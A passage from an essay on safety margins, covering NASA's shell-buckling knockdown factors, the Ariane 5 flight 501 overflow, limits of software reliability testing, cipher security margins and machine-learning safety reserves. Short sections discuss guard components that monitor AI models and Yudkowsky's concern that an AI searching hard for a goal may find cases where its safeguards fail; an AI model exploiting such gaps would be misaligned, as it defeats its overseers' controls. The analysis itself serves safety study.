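NASA used the old factors successfully on the space shuttle's boosters and external tank, but they made rockets heavier than necessary. Many of the early test cylinders were poorly made by later standards, because nobody recognised the importance of small imperfections until around 1950. In high-precision tests, cylinders often reach 70% to 90% of the classical load. In 2007 the NASA Engineering and Safety Center set up the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project to develop less conservative factors for modern launch vehicles.

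The project crushed eight aluminium-lithium cylinders 8 feet across and two full-size ones 27.5 feet across. Lovejoy, Hilburger and Gardner describe the full-size tests in *Test and Analysis of Full-Scale 27.5-Foot-Diameter Stiffened Metallic Launch Vehicle Cylinders*. Each cylinder was welded together from eight ribbed panels originally made for the shuttle's external tank. The engineers scanned the walls and put the measured imperfections into a computer model before loading the cylinders to failure.

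The first cylinder held well beyond the predicted load. Because a pressurised cylinder failing at such a high load could be dangerous, the engineers stopped and lowered the internal pressure, then resumed loading until it buckled. The second, under combined compression and bending, buckled at 82% of its classical load. The model had predicted 74%, and the old guideline gave 54% for a comparable uniform cylinder. By that comparison, the cylinder carried about 50% more load than the guideline would have allowed.

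The model was wrong about some details. In the first cylinder, the skin between the ribs buckled locally near the welds, and the wall began to lose stiffness at 40% of the classical load instead of the predicted 55%. The panels also had a slightly larger radius than the finished cylinder, so the builders pulled the edges together to close a 15.7-inch gap, which created stresses in the metal that the original model left out. When Lovejoy and colleagues added these stresses and those from welding to the model, the predicted strains around the cylinder matched the measured ones better. Both buckling predictions erred on the safe side, but two cylinders are too few to show that such errors are always on the safe side.

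According to NASA, the project's metal tests led to new knockdown factors, and its results influenced the design of the agency's Space Launch System. The 2020 revision of SP-8007 keeps the old curve for early design work and for parts where buckling does not determine the weight. It adds two methods, one using Koiter's theory and the other using detailed simulation. Designers who verify a shell by simulation alone must first validate their models against tests, aiming for agreement within 10%, and must include measured or worst-case imperfections.

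Feynman faulted the rules for the shuttle's engines for lowering margins because nothing had failed yet. The knockdown project had better grounds for lowering them, because its engineers broke new shells and measured their flaws before proposing new factors. But the new factors rely more on models than the old curve did, so an effect missing from the models could use up part of the margin.

### Shells unlike the ones tested

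The knockdown factor works because engineers have tested many similar shells to failure, and manufacturers keep the imperfections in new shells within the range of those in the tested ones. The designer does not need to know which dent will start the collapse, since each test cylinder had its own dents and buckled where it was weakest. Imperfections also follow patterns. Large cylinders built from a fixed number of curved panels, for example, tend to be slightly oval, with waves around the circumference that match the number of panels. Engineers can use these patterns to estimate the imperfections in a factory's next shell before it is built.

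Neither reason applies to a new kind of shell. For layered composite cylinders, SP-8007 recommends a slightly modified version of the factor for plain metal ones. This recommendation is supported by tests on three two-layer cylinders of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine cylinders of wound glass fibre. Composite walls can have wavy fibres and gaps between strips of material, and their strength depends on the order and direction of the layers. A designer could still put R/t into the formula, but the result would be based mainly on metal cylinders crushed before 1960.

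Nemeth and Starnes note that relevant data often do not exist for a new design, and that the basic recommendation in NASA's guides is to back any knockdown factor with experiments. The project therefore tested composite shells separately. *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* describes one of these tests, conducted in December 2017. Familiar metal shells can also have untested features. *Test and Analysis Correlation of a Large-Scale, Orthogrid-Stiffened Metallic Cylinder* reports the project's finding that the thick strips along welded seams can significantly reduce a cylinder's buckling load.

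### Verdict on the six conditions

Engineers can measure the compression on a shell and the shell's strength in the same unit. More compression brings a given shell closer to collapse, although internal pressure usually helps it and a deeper dent is not always worse. A slight increase in load can destroy the shell, and a tiny change in its shape can greatly alter its strength. Engineers can still set a margin because tests give a lower bound on strength, even though the full distribution is poorly known. Compression starts the collapse at a weak spot, but it did the same in the test cylinders, so the measured strengths already include this effect. The margin therefore depends most on how closely the tested shells match the one in use. The match is good for familiar metal cylinders and poor for new materials and designs.

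## The margin claimed for the software of Ariane 5

Software engineers can also carry a margin over from one object to another. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European satellite launcher, veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The fault was in a guidance program that the launcher's builders had taken almost unchanged from its predecessor, Ariane 4. They had left part of the program unprotected against large numbers, partly because they believed that part had a large margin of safety.

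### The loss of flight 501

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the launcher to its inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit measured which way the launcher was pointing and how it was moving, and the main computer used the data to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. The launcher carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

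Before lift-off, each unit aligned itself by working out which way was down and which way was north, assuming the launcher was standing still. To check the alignment, the program calculated horizontal bias, a quantity related to the horizontal velocity the unit senses. It stored the result as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

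The program kept making this calculation after lift-off. At 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the horizontal bias in the standby unit passed the limit. The conversion caused an error, and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same. It then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The nozzles swivelled to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the launcher turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Air pressure pulled the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

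The alignment function had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could stop a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it so that both launchers could use the same software. It destroyed the launcher about ten seconds before it was due to switch off.

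### The margin on horizontal bias

The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk of overflowing. They protected four and left three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety". They did not protect all seven because every check takes computing time, and they had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer.

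The 80% target was an ordinary safety margin. But the engineers preserved it partly by leaving out checks, and spare computing time could not stop a number from overflowing.

Horizontal bias also had a load, the highest value the variable would reach in flight, and a strength, 32,767. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board confirmed that on Ariane 4 the variable could not reach that limit during the first 40 seconds of flight and had an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, on which horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. Suppose that horizontal bias grows in proportion to horizontal velocity and that it peaked at a quarter of the limit on Ariane 4. The safety factor on Ariane 4 would have been 4, which is generous by the standards of most structures, but on Ariane 5 the variable would have reached 125% of the limit.

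Nobody seems to have done even this calculation. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification. The supplier therefore had no reason to test the unit on that path. It did rigorously test the unit under environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5. Those tests gave the hardware a conventional margin but did not show what the program would do with larger numbers.

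The project also ran many simulations of complete flights, but with software models in place of the two real units. The engineers had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified and partly because the test signals would have been too imprecise. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better than none. After the accident, simulations using the real program and the recorded flight path reproduced the failure, so a single test on the right path would have found it.

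### Two units with the same fault

A second unit protects well against random hardware failures. If each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight because of a bad component, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in a million. But both units run the same instructions on nearly the same measurements, so if a flight path triggers a program fault that stops one, it will stop the other too. On flight 501, the backup hardly reduced the chance of losing guidance to this fault.

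The instruction to shut down made sense only for hardware failures, where a healthy unit can take over from a broken one. On flight 501 it switched off two units with no physical fault. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and noted that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the launcher's attitude. It also objected to the programme's view that software should count as correct until shown to be at fault, and thought engineers should instead assume it is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct.

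### Why programs have no general safety factor

The overflow was simple in that it involved one quantity and one limit. Most program faults have no such limit. Suppose a program divides by the difference between a speed and 700. It works at 699 and at 701 but fails at exactly 700. If a plank has held a lighter weight and a heavier one, engineers can infer that it will hold any weight in between. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) points out that testers cannot interpolate in this way between the inputs they have tried, because programs are not continuous.

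Testing every input is seldom possible either. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software normally cannot have the usual kind of margin. Arguing from extra strength to reliability depends on continuity and an identifiable stress, and software normally lacks both. Programs tend to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a designer who wanted a safety factor of 1.5 would not know which quantity to multiply. Some quantities, such as the number of tasks an operating system is running, do behave like a stress, but Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody clearly understands how they affect failures. They regard "stress testing" of software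 mainly as a way to find bugs.

Ariane 501 is therefore not the purest example of their argument, since an excessive level of one quantity did cause the failure. The difficulty was knowing which quantity mattered. A flight program contains many internal variables, and a margin on one does not protect against an error in another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that moving the same functions from software into circuits would not help much, because the trouble comes from mistakes in a complex design. Neural networks are different because most of them compute continuous functions of their inputs.

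### How much testing a reliability claim needs

If engineers can't give a program extra strength, they might instead run it long enough to show that it rarely fails. A common target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

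Suppose the program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 99% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, the testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with λ = 10⁻⁹ would have only a 1% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.01 gives T = ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ hours. At about 8,766 hours a year, the test would take 525,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about 52 years, provided no copy failed and nobody changed the program in the meantime.

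Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian route, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For a tester who starts with no opinion, the probability that a program will run for a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and about a one in a million chance of another 10⁹. A tester who began with more confidence in the software would calculate better odds, but most of the resulting confidence would come from that initial belief rather than the test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli also concluded that testing could not support claims of reliability at this level.

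Finding and fixing faults during the test helps less and less as the work goes on, because the faults that show up most often are removed first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run to be confident in the repaired program.

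All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the software receives in service. Half a million years of simulated Ariane 4 flights would never have revealed the overflow. The same assumption limits estimates of how often a language model will fail in some rare way.

A good record with earlier products gives only modest support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and we began with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. This assumes the next product is similar to the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. Some software is very reliable. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but their owners learned how reliable they were by using them.

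### Checks, spare capacity, diverse versions and proof

Programmers can still protect a program in other ways, most simply with a range check. If the conversion had stored every value above 32,767 as 32,767, the flight would probably have continued, since nothing in flight depended on the result. But a range check limits the damage from only one kind of error, and the programmer must foresee that error and decide what the program should do when it occurs. The board asked for a review of the range of every variable in the flight software and of every unstated assumption about the values that the equipment supplies.

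Programmers can also leave spare capacity, as the Ariane team did with computing time. Storing the horizontal bias as a 32-bit integer would have taken two extra bytes of memory and raised the limit from 32,767 to about 2.1 billion, a factor of some 65,000. Few structural engineers can get so large a factor with so few extra resources. Like any safety factor, though, it would have covered only one way of failing, in this case a value too large for the integer to hold.

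Diverse versions, written by separate teams for the same task, are meant to avoid the weakness of an identical backup. The system compares their outputs or votes on them. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in 1,000 inputs would fail together once in a million. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if the versions had failed independently.

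This can happen even if the teams don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Both fail on one hard input in 100, which is one input in 10,000 overall. That is ten times better than a single version, but 100 times worse than if the failures were independent. On Ariane 5, a second team might have chosen a larger integer, but it would also have worked from a specification that left out the flight path, and might have made the same assumption.

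A mathematical proof can cover every input, which makes it the best answer to the discontinuity of programs. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. Other branches of engineering, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, use design margins to guard against differences between the description and reality, and software has no equivalent. A proof that horizontal bias never overflows would have needed to assume an upper limit on horizontal velocity. With Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have been valid and the launcher would still have been lost. However, the proof would have recorded the assumption, so a reviewer could have compared it with Ariane 5's flight path.

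Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safety systems. Testers can realistically check a claim of that size, because about 46,000 demands without a failure would support it with 99% confidence. I find this the most convincing of the replies because it keeps the claim within the limits of testing and uses equipment that works on different principles to cover the remaining risk.

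### What Bloomfield and Rushby carry over to AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply the experience of aircraft and nuclear software to AI. They divide the traditional process into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings and looking for hazards to checking the finished program and arguing the case for its safety. By their account, the failures in modern aircraft came from safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and no accident came from a failure to check software against its specification. Ariane 501 fits this pattern fairly well, since the shutdown followed the specification, which did not include the flight path.

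Both parts are difficult for AI systems. Developers do not understand in detail how a trained model works, so they can't check it against a specification as they would an ordinary program. They also sell general-purpose models for uses they can't list in advance, which makes it hard to describe the surroundings or look for hazards. That leaves random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give very low confidence. In their view, evaluators lack a theory that would take them "from something measured to something useful".

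Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting protection around the model. One option is a guard, a separate and simpler component that checks the model's behaviour while it runs. Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Diverse models can also back each other up, although they may not fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on adjustments to the model itself to a fox guarding a henhouse, yet the company and national safety frameworks they examined did this and included none of the protections they recommend.

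Their example of a nuclear reactor shows how a guard can restore a safety margin. A protection system monitors a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and can act well before any of them becomes dangerous. Engineers can state the temperature margin in degrees even if they can't state a margin for the program that controls the reactor. An AI system that runs a chemical plant could have a similar guard. It is much harder to see what a guard would measure for a model that answers questions or writes code. If the guard were another trained model, its developers would have to find a way to assure that model too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models. They suggest starting with a range of representative uses and working through the eight steps for each.

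### Verdict on the six conditions

Horizontal bias and computing time are both measurable, but most program faults have no scale on which to set a margin. Failure was monotone in horizontal bias, since too large a value always overflowed, but a program as a whole may fail on one input and work on a larger one. Software also lacks continuity, since one more unit of horizontal bias or one wrong character in the code can make the difference between normal operation and shutdown. Engineers could have calculated the range of loads from the planned flight path, but did not. No adversary was looking for the weakness, although the flight path exposed it in both units. The program in use matched the tested one more closely than a wing in use can match a tested wing, because copies of software are exact and do not wear out. However, the conditions of use differed from those tested, and on Ariane 5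 that difference was enough to eliminate a margin that had been adequate.

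## Security margins of ciphers against an intelligent attacker

Ciphers scramble messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Unlike Ariane 5, they have to withstand people who are trying to make them fail. Cryptographers use the term "security margin" for ciphers too. The margin of the most widely used cipher has survived 25 years of public attacks, but another scheme lost its entire margin to one new idea in 2022.

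### Random and chosen loads

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited defence budget among several sites, against either chance or an adversary. They assumed that damage falls in proportion to spending. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect, whereas the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

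Suppose an owner has 10 units of money to spend on protecting two depots. Each depot would lose 100 units of stock if hit, and each unit of money spent on it cuts that loss by 8. A storm will hit one depot, with a 60% chance that it is the northern one, so a unit of money saves an average of 4.8 units of stock in the north and 3.2 in the south. A saboteur looks at the defences first and then attacks the depot where the damage will be greater.

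| Spending (north, south) | Average loss from the storm | Loss from the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 52 | 100 |
| 6, 4 | 58.4 | 68 |
| 5, 5 | 60 | 60 |

The allocation that works best against the storm gives no protection against the saboteur. Spending in proportion to the probabilities, as in the middle row, is not the best choice against either. Golany and colleagues also found that neither of their optimal policies matched the common practice of proportional spending.

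Extra strength still helps against the saboteur, since the even split saves 40 units out of 100. But the owner must judge the defences by their weakest point instead of by an average over likely loads. The formula for β no longer applies, because the load now depends on the strength.

### A margin measured in work

The method of a modern cipher is public, and only the key is secret. An attacker can always try every key, but a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Aumasson (2019) calculates in *Too Much Crypto* that all the world's Bitcoin miners, at their pace at the time, would need 2³⁸ years, or about 270 billion years, to compute their hash function 2¹²⁸ times.

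The load on a cipher is the amount of work an attacker can do, and its strength is the amount of work a successful attack takes. Cryptographers count both in powers of two, so a cipher with "100-bit security" takes about 2¹⁰⁰ operations to break. Every bit added to the key doubles the work of trying all keys but adds very little work for the user. Doubling the strength of a bridge takes far more steel, which is one reason structural safety factors stay near 1.5 or 2 while ciphers can have factors in the billions.

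Attackers can make some choices that reduce this margin by a known amount. For example, an attacker who wants to find any one of a million keys can expect to need a million times fewer operations, which lowers the security level from 128 bits to about 108.

A more serious danger is a shortcut that avoids trying every key. To make shortcuts harder to find, designers build a cipher by repeating a simple step, called a round, many times. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001, works on blocks of 16 bytes. In each round, it replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with part of the key. A change to one byte spreads to four bytes after one round and to all 16 after two. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has 10 rounds.

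Cryptographers test a cipher built from repeated rounds by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the number of rounds in the full cipher minus the number that the best public attack can break.

### How far attacks on AES have come

Attacks that are clearly faster than trying every key have reached seven rounds of AES-128. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2013), the standard reference, describes an attack that needs somewhat less than 2¹⁰⁰ units each of data, time and memory.

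Attacks of this type work because four rounds don't scramble a message completely. If 256 messages differ only in their first byte, the list of their first bytes after four rounds could in principle take 2²⁰⁴⁸ forms, but the structure of AES allows at most 2²⁰⁰. The attacker computes a table of these possible lists in advance. He then guesses the few key bytes that matter in the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds, and looks up the resulting list. If the guess is wrong, the list will almost certainly not be in the table. A table with 2²⁰⁰ entries is no use against a 128-bit key, but later cryptographers found ways to make it much smaller.

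In July 2026, Nasr and Carlini of Anthropic improved on the 2013 attack in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, using a method found by Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview. The method describes each list by a fingerprint that does not depend on one unknown key byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte. This cut the running time from 2⁹⁹ to between about 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), submitted a day after Anthropic's announcement, improved the same attack using the same part of the S-box.

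The gain is smaller than it sounds because the faster attack also needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that in a version balancing time against data, the attack's complexity falls only from 2⁹⁹ to about 2⁹⁶. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result.

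The size of the margin depends on what counts as a break. Practical attacks reach six of AES-128's ten rounds, leaving a margin of four. Attacks needing far fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations reach seven, leaving three. One attack covers all ten rounds in about 2¹²⁶ operations, so by the strictest definition there is no margin. Aumasson ignores it because, once its other requirements are included, it takes more resources than trying every key. The argument over cracked turbine blades on the space shuttle was similar, since a looser definition of failure gave a higher safety factor. However, cryptographers publish the resources each attack needs, so readers can apply their own definition.

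Dividing 10 rounds by 7 gives about 1.4, which is close to the factor for aircraft wings only by coincidence. Each round multiplies the attacker's work rather than adding a fixed amount of strength. In 2019, the best attack on five rounds took about 2¹⁶ operations, and two more rounds raised this to nearly 2¹⁰⁰.

### The argument that margins are too large

Aumasson argues in *Too Much Crypto* that several standard algorithms have more rounds than they need. Designers who enter a new algorithm in a competition choose a high number of rounds because an early break would eliminate it. That is sensible at the time, but nobody lowers the number after years of failed attacks. Fewer rounds would make AES-128 about 1.1 times as fast and ChaCha, a cipher common in web traffic, about 2.5 times as fast.

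The table gives his proposals, with the state of attacks in November 2025 according to Aumasson's *6 years after too much crypto*. BLAKE2b and SHA-3 are hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint.

| Algorithm | Standard rounds | Proposed rounds | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | practical on 6 |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2⁵⁷ operations on 6, 2¹⁴⁸ on 7 |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 | none practical, even on reduced versions |
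| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | practical on 5 |

He argues that an attack that takes 2²⁰⁰ operations is as impossible as one that takes 2²⁵⁶, so an algorithm is no less secure in practice if its best known attack drops from 2²⁵⁶ operations to 2²⁰⁰. He also points out that attackers usually have easier options, such as exploiting a software bug in the victim's device. Extra rounds don't prevent this. *Too Much Crypto explained*, which the language model GPT 5.5 drafted and Aumasson edited, compares excessive rounds to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers.

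In one example from the 2020 version of the paper, he imagines an attack on AES-128 that takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations, and an attacker with ten billion processors that each perform ten billion operations a second. He says that even a one-in-a-million chance of success would take more than twelve thousand years. By his own figures, it would take more than twelve thousand seconds, or about three and a half hours. No such attack or set of processors exists, but the example shows that 2¹⁰⁰ operations is a smaller security margin than he suggests.

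Other cryptographers want larger margins. In a 2009 post that Aumasson quotes, Bruce Schneier advised designers who can break n rounds of a cipher to use 2n or 3n, and suggested 16 rounds for AES-128. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers the eight-round version too risky. Aumasson doesn't expect the standards bodies to change their round counts.

In his 2025 review, he marked all four proposals as having passed the test of time. The results for ChaCha can also be read less favorably. The number of operations needed to attack seven rounds fell from 2²³⁸ to 2¹⁴⁸ in about six years, and the proposed version has only one more round. Another reduction of the same size would bring the number to 2⁵⁸, although the attack also needs an impossible amount of data. The proposal for AES saves only about 10%, and modern processors have built-in AES circuits, so there is little reason to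 take even a small risk.

Aumasson and Schneier disagree mostly about whether attacks will keep improving. Aumasson thinks they plateau once cryptographers have tried the main techniques, but he accepts that big improvements tend to come from new types of attack. It is hard to predict from past progress when someone will find one. Schneier's larger reserve is meant to cover such attacks, much as an engineer's safety factor is meant to cover unknown failure mechanisms.

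### The sudden failure of SIKE

Aumasson limits his claims to symmetric algorithms like AES, where both sides share a secret key. Public-key schemes let people communicate securely without sharing a secret beforehand. SIKE was a public-key scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most older public-key schemes. It had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition by 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one of its parameter sets in about an hour on a single processor core.

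The designers intended that parameter set to be about as hard to break as AES-128. A core running at three billion steps a second performs about 2⁴³ steps in an hour, so on this rough comparison the scheme lost about 85 bits of security at once.

SIKE's security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden path between two elliptic curves. The scheme also made some extra points on the curves public so that both sides could arrive at the same key, and Castryck and Decru used these points to recover the secret. As *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* explains, nobody showed the general path-finding problem to be easy, and other schemes based on it survive. The margin was an estimate of how hard SIKE was to break by known methods, and the new attack used a different one. Longer keys would not have restored the margin, because they only modestly increase the computation this attack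 needs.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, failed less completely in 2026. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make it easier to attack, but nobody knew of one in HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found one after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The estimated work needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. Doubling the key size would restore the margin but remove much of HAWK's advantage in efficiency. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST process.

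The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) why public-key schemes are more exposed than symmetric ciphers. Public-key schemes need a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the holder of the secret, and only a few known problems have the right structure. An attacker may find another shortcut in the same structure. Symmetric ciphers don't need a hidden shortcut, so designers can make them as messy as they like.

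Extra rounds have also protected symmetric ciphers from large advances in attacks. LEA is a 24-round cipher for small devices, and the best published attack on 13 of its rounds took 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic says its model found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. A 13-round version of LEA would now be useless, but the full cipher has 11 more rounds.

NASA's tests on rocket shells gave a reasonable lower bound on strength, but a published attack on a cipher gives only an upper bound. It shows that a certain amount of work is enough to break the cipher, and a better attack may exist that nobody has found or published. For SIKE, the upper bound was far above the work actually needed.

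AI may bring such discoveries sooner. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical method relevant to two of the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. A review group of 21 cryptographers said the work "falls far short" of breaking them, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Rumours had also spread that an AI company had broken RSA, an older public-key scheme that protects much online banking, but Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that no practical break has been found.

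### The security mindset and AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use computer security to argue that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe. In his writings on the "security mindset", Yudkowsky says that a bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack the opponent can think of. Failed attacks make it more likely that a design is secure but cannot prove it, and the designer's own failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence. He therefore advises treating every scheme as flawed until it has survived sustained attack by other people.

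Yudkowsky worries that an AI system searching very hard for the best way to reach a goal may find the rare case in which a safeguard fails, much as an attacker would. He doesn't assume that the system will be hostile, and he accepts that a well-designed one should not be an adversary. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares compare the problem with computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors. They take from computer security the lesson that an intelligent search finds edge cases that ordinary use would almost never produce.

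Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher who published a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, thinks security is a poor model for AI. He argues that security engineers face an adversary from the start, while AI developers would face a hostile system only if they created one, so they should concentrate on training systems that don't look for flaws in their safeguards. His argument has some force, but it doesn't cover hostile users, who can already choose inputs that make neural networks fail.

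The history of ciphers gives some support to both sides. SIKE failed in the way Yudkowsky warns about, after years of expert review. AES shows that a margin can hold against intelligent attackers, but it has advantages that AI safeguards lack. Cryptographers can estimate how much work each known attack on AES takes, and adding a round increases that work for all of them. Nobody knows how to make a comparable addition to a language model's safeguards and calculate how much harder they have become to defeat.

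### Verdict on the six conditions

Cryptographers can measure load and strength in operations, but their figure for strength is only the number of operations the best known attack needs. An attacker with more computing power can do everything a weaker one can, so a cipher that fails against the weaker attacker also fails against the stronger one. Adding rounds to a cipher usually strengthens it, but added complexity alone may not. For example, an extra component in the German Enigma machine prevented it from ever encrypting a letter as itself, which helped the codebreakers. The work required by known attacks rises predictably with key length, but a new idea can reduce it suddenly, and nobody has a probability distribution for new ideas. Because attackers look for weaknesses, designers assume that the attacker knows the method and can choose the messages, and they invite others to attack the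 cipher. The tested algorithm is identical to the one in use, but the software and devices around it differ and are often easier to attack.

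## Proven distances to the nearest error in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "panda" or "ostrich". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers can sometimes prove that no change to a given picture below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer, whereas cryptographers can only estimate a cipher's strength from the attacks they know of. These proven distances are much like the margin of a rope, but they are usually very short.

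### Varshney's safety reserves

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for machine-learning versions of the four groups of safety principles that Möller and Hansson collected. For safety reserves, he started from risk, which in machine learning means a model's average loss. The loss measures how wrong each prediction is.

Developers train a model to have a low average loss on a set of examples. This works well if the examples resemble the cases the model will meet later, and Varshney writes θ for whatever the developers don't know about those cases. R(h,θ) is the risk of model h if the unknown conditions turn out to be θ. R*(θ) is the risk of the best model they could have chosen had they known θ in advance. His safety reserves limit one of two quantities:

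max over θ of R(h,θ)/R*(θ), or max over θ of [R(h,θ) − R*(θ)]

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin, except that lower values are better here. A model that was ideal under every condition would have a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0.

The two quantities can favour different models. Suppose developers build software that reads medical scans, and they don't know whether doctors will use it to screen healthy people or to examine patients on a ward. The table gives invented error rates.

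| | Screening | Ward | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 3% | 11% | 3 | 2 points |
| Model B | 1.5% | 15% | 1.5 | 5 points |

Model B has the better worst-case ratio, and model A has the better worst-case difference. If the two uses are equally common, model A will misread fewer scans.

Neither quantity requires probabilities for the conditions, so both can be used under what Hansson calls genuine uncertainty. But the developers must list the conditions that might occur and estimate R*(θ) for each. Varshney's examples include how common each category is in practice, how many training labels are wrong, and which kinds of patient a small group of future cases will come from. A condition missing from the list gets no reserve, as happened with the Ariane 5 flight path. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh,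 2016) uses a similar ratio for fairness, and suggests capping the risk of harm to a protected group at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else.

Risk is an average over many inputs, so a model can have low risk under every condition on the list and still fail on almost any picture that someone deliberately alters.

### Adversarial inputs

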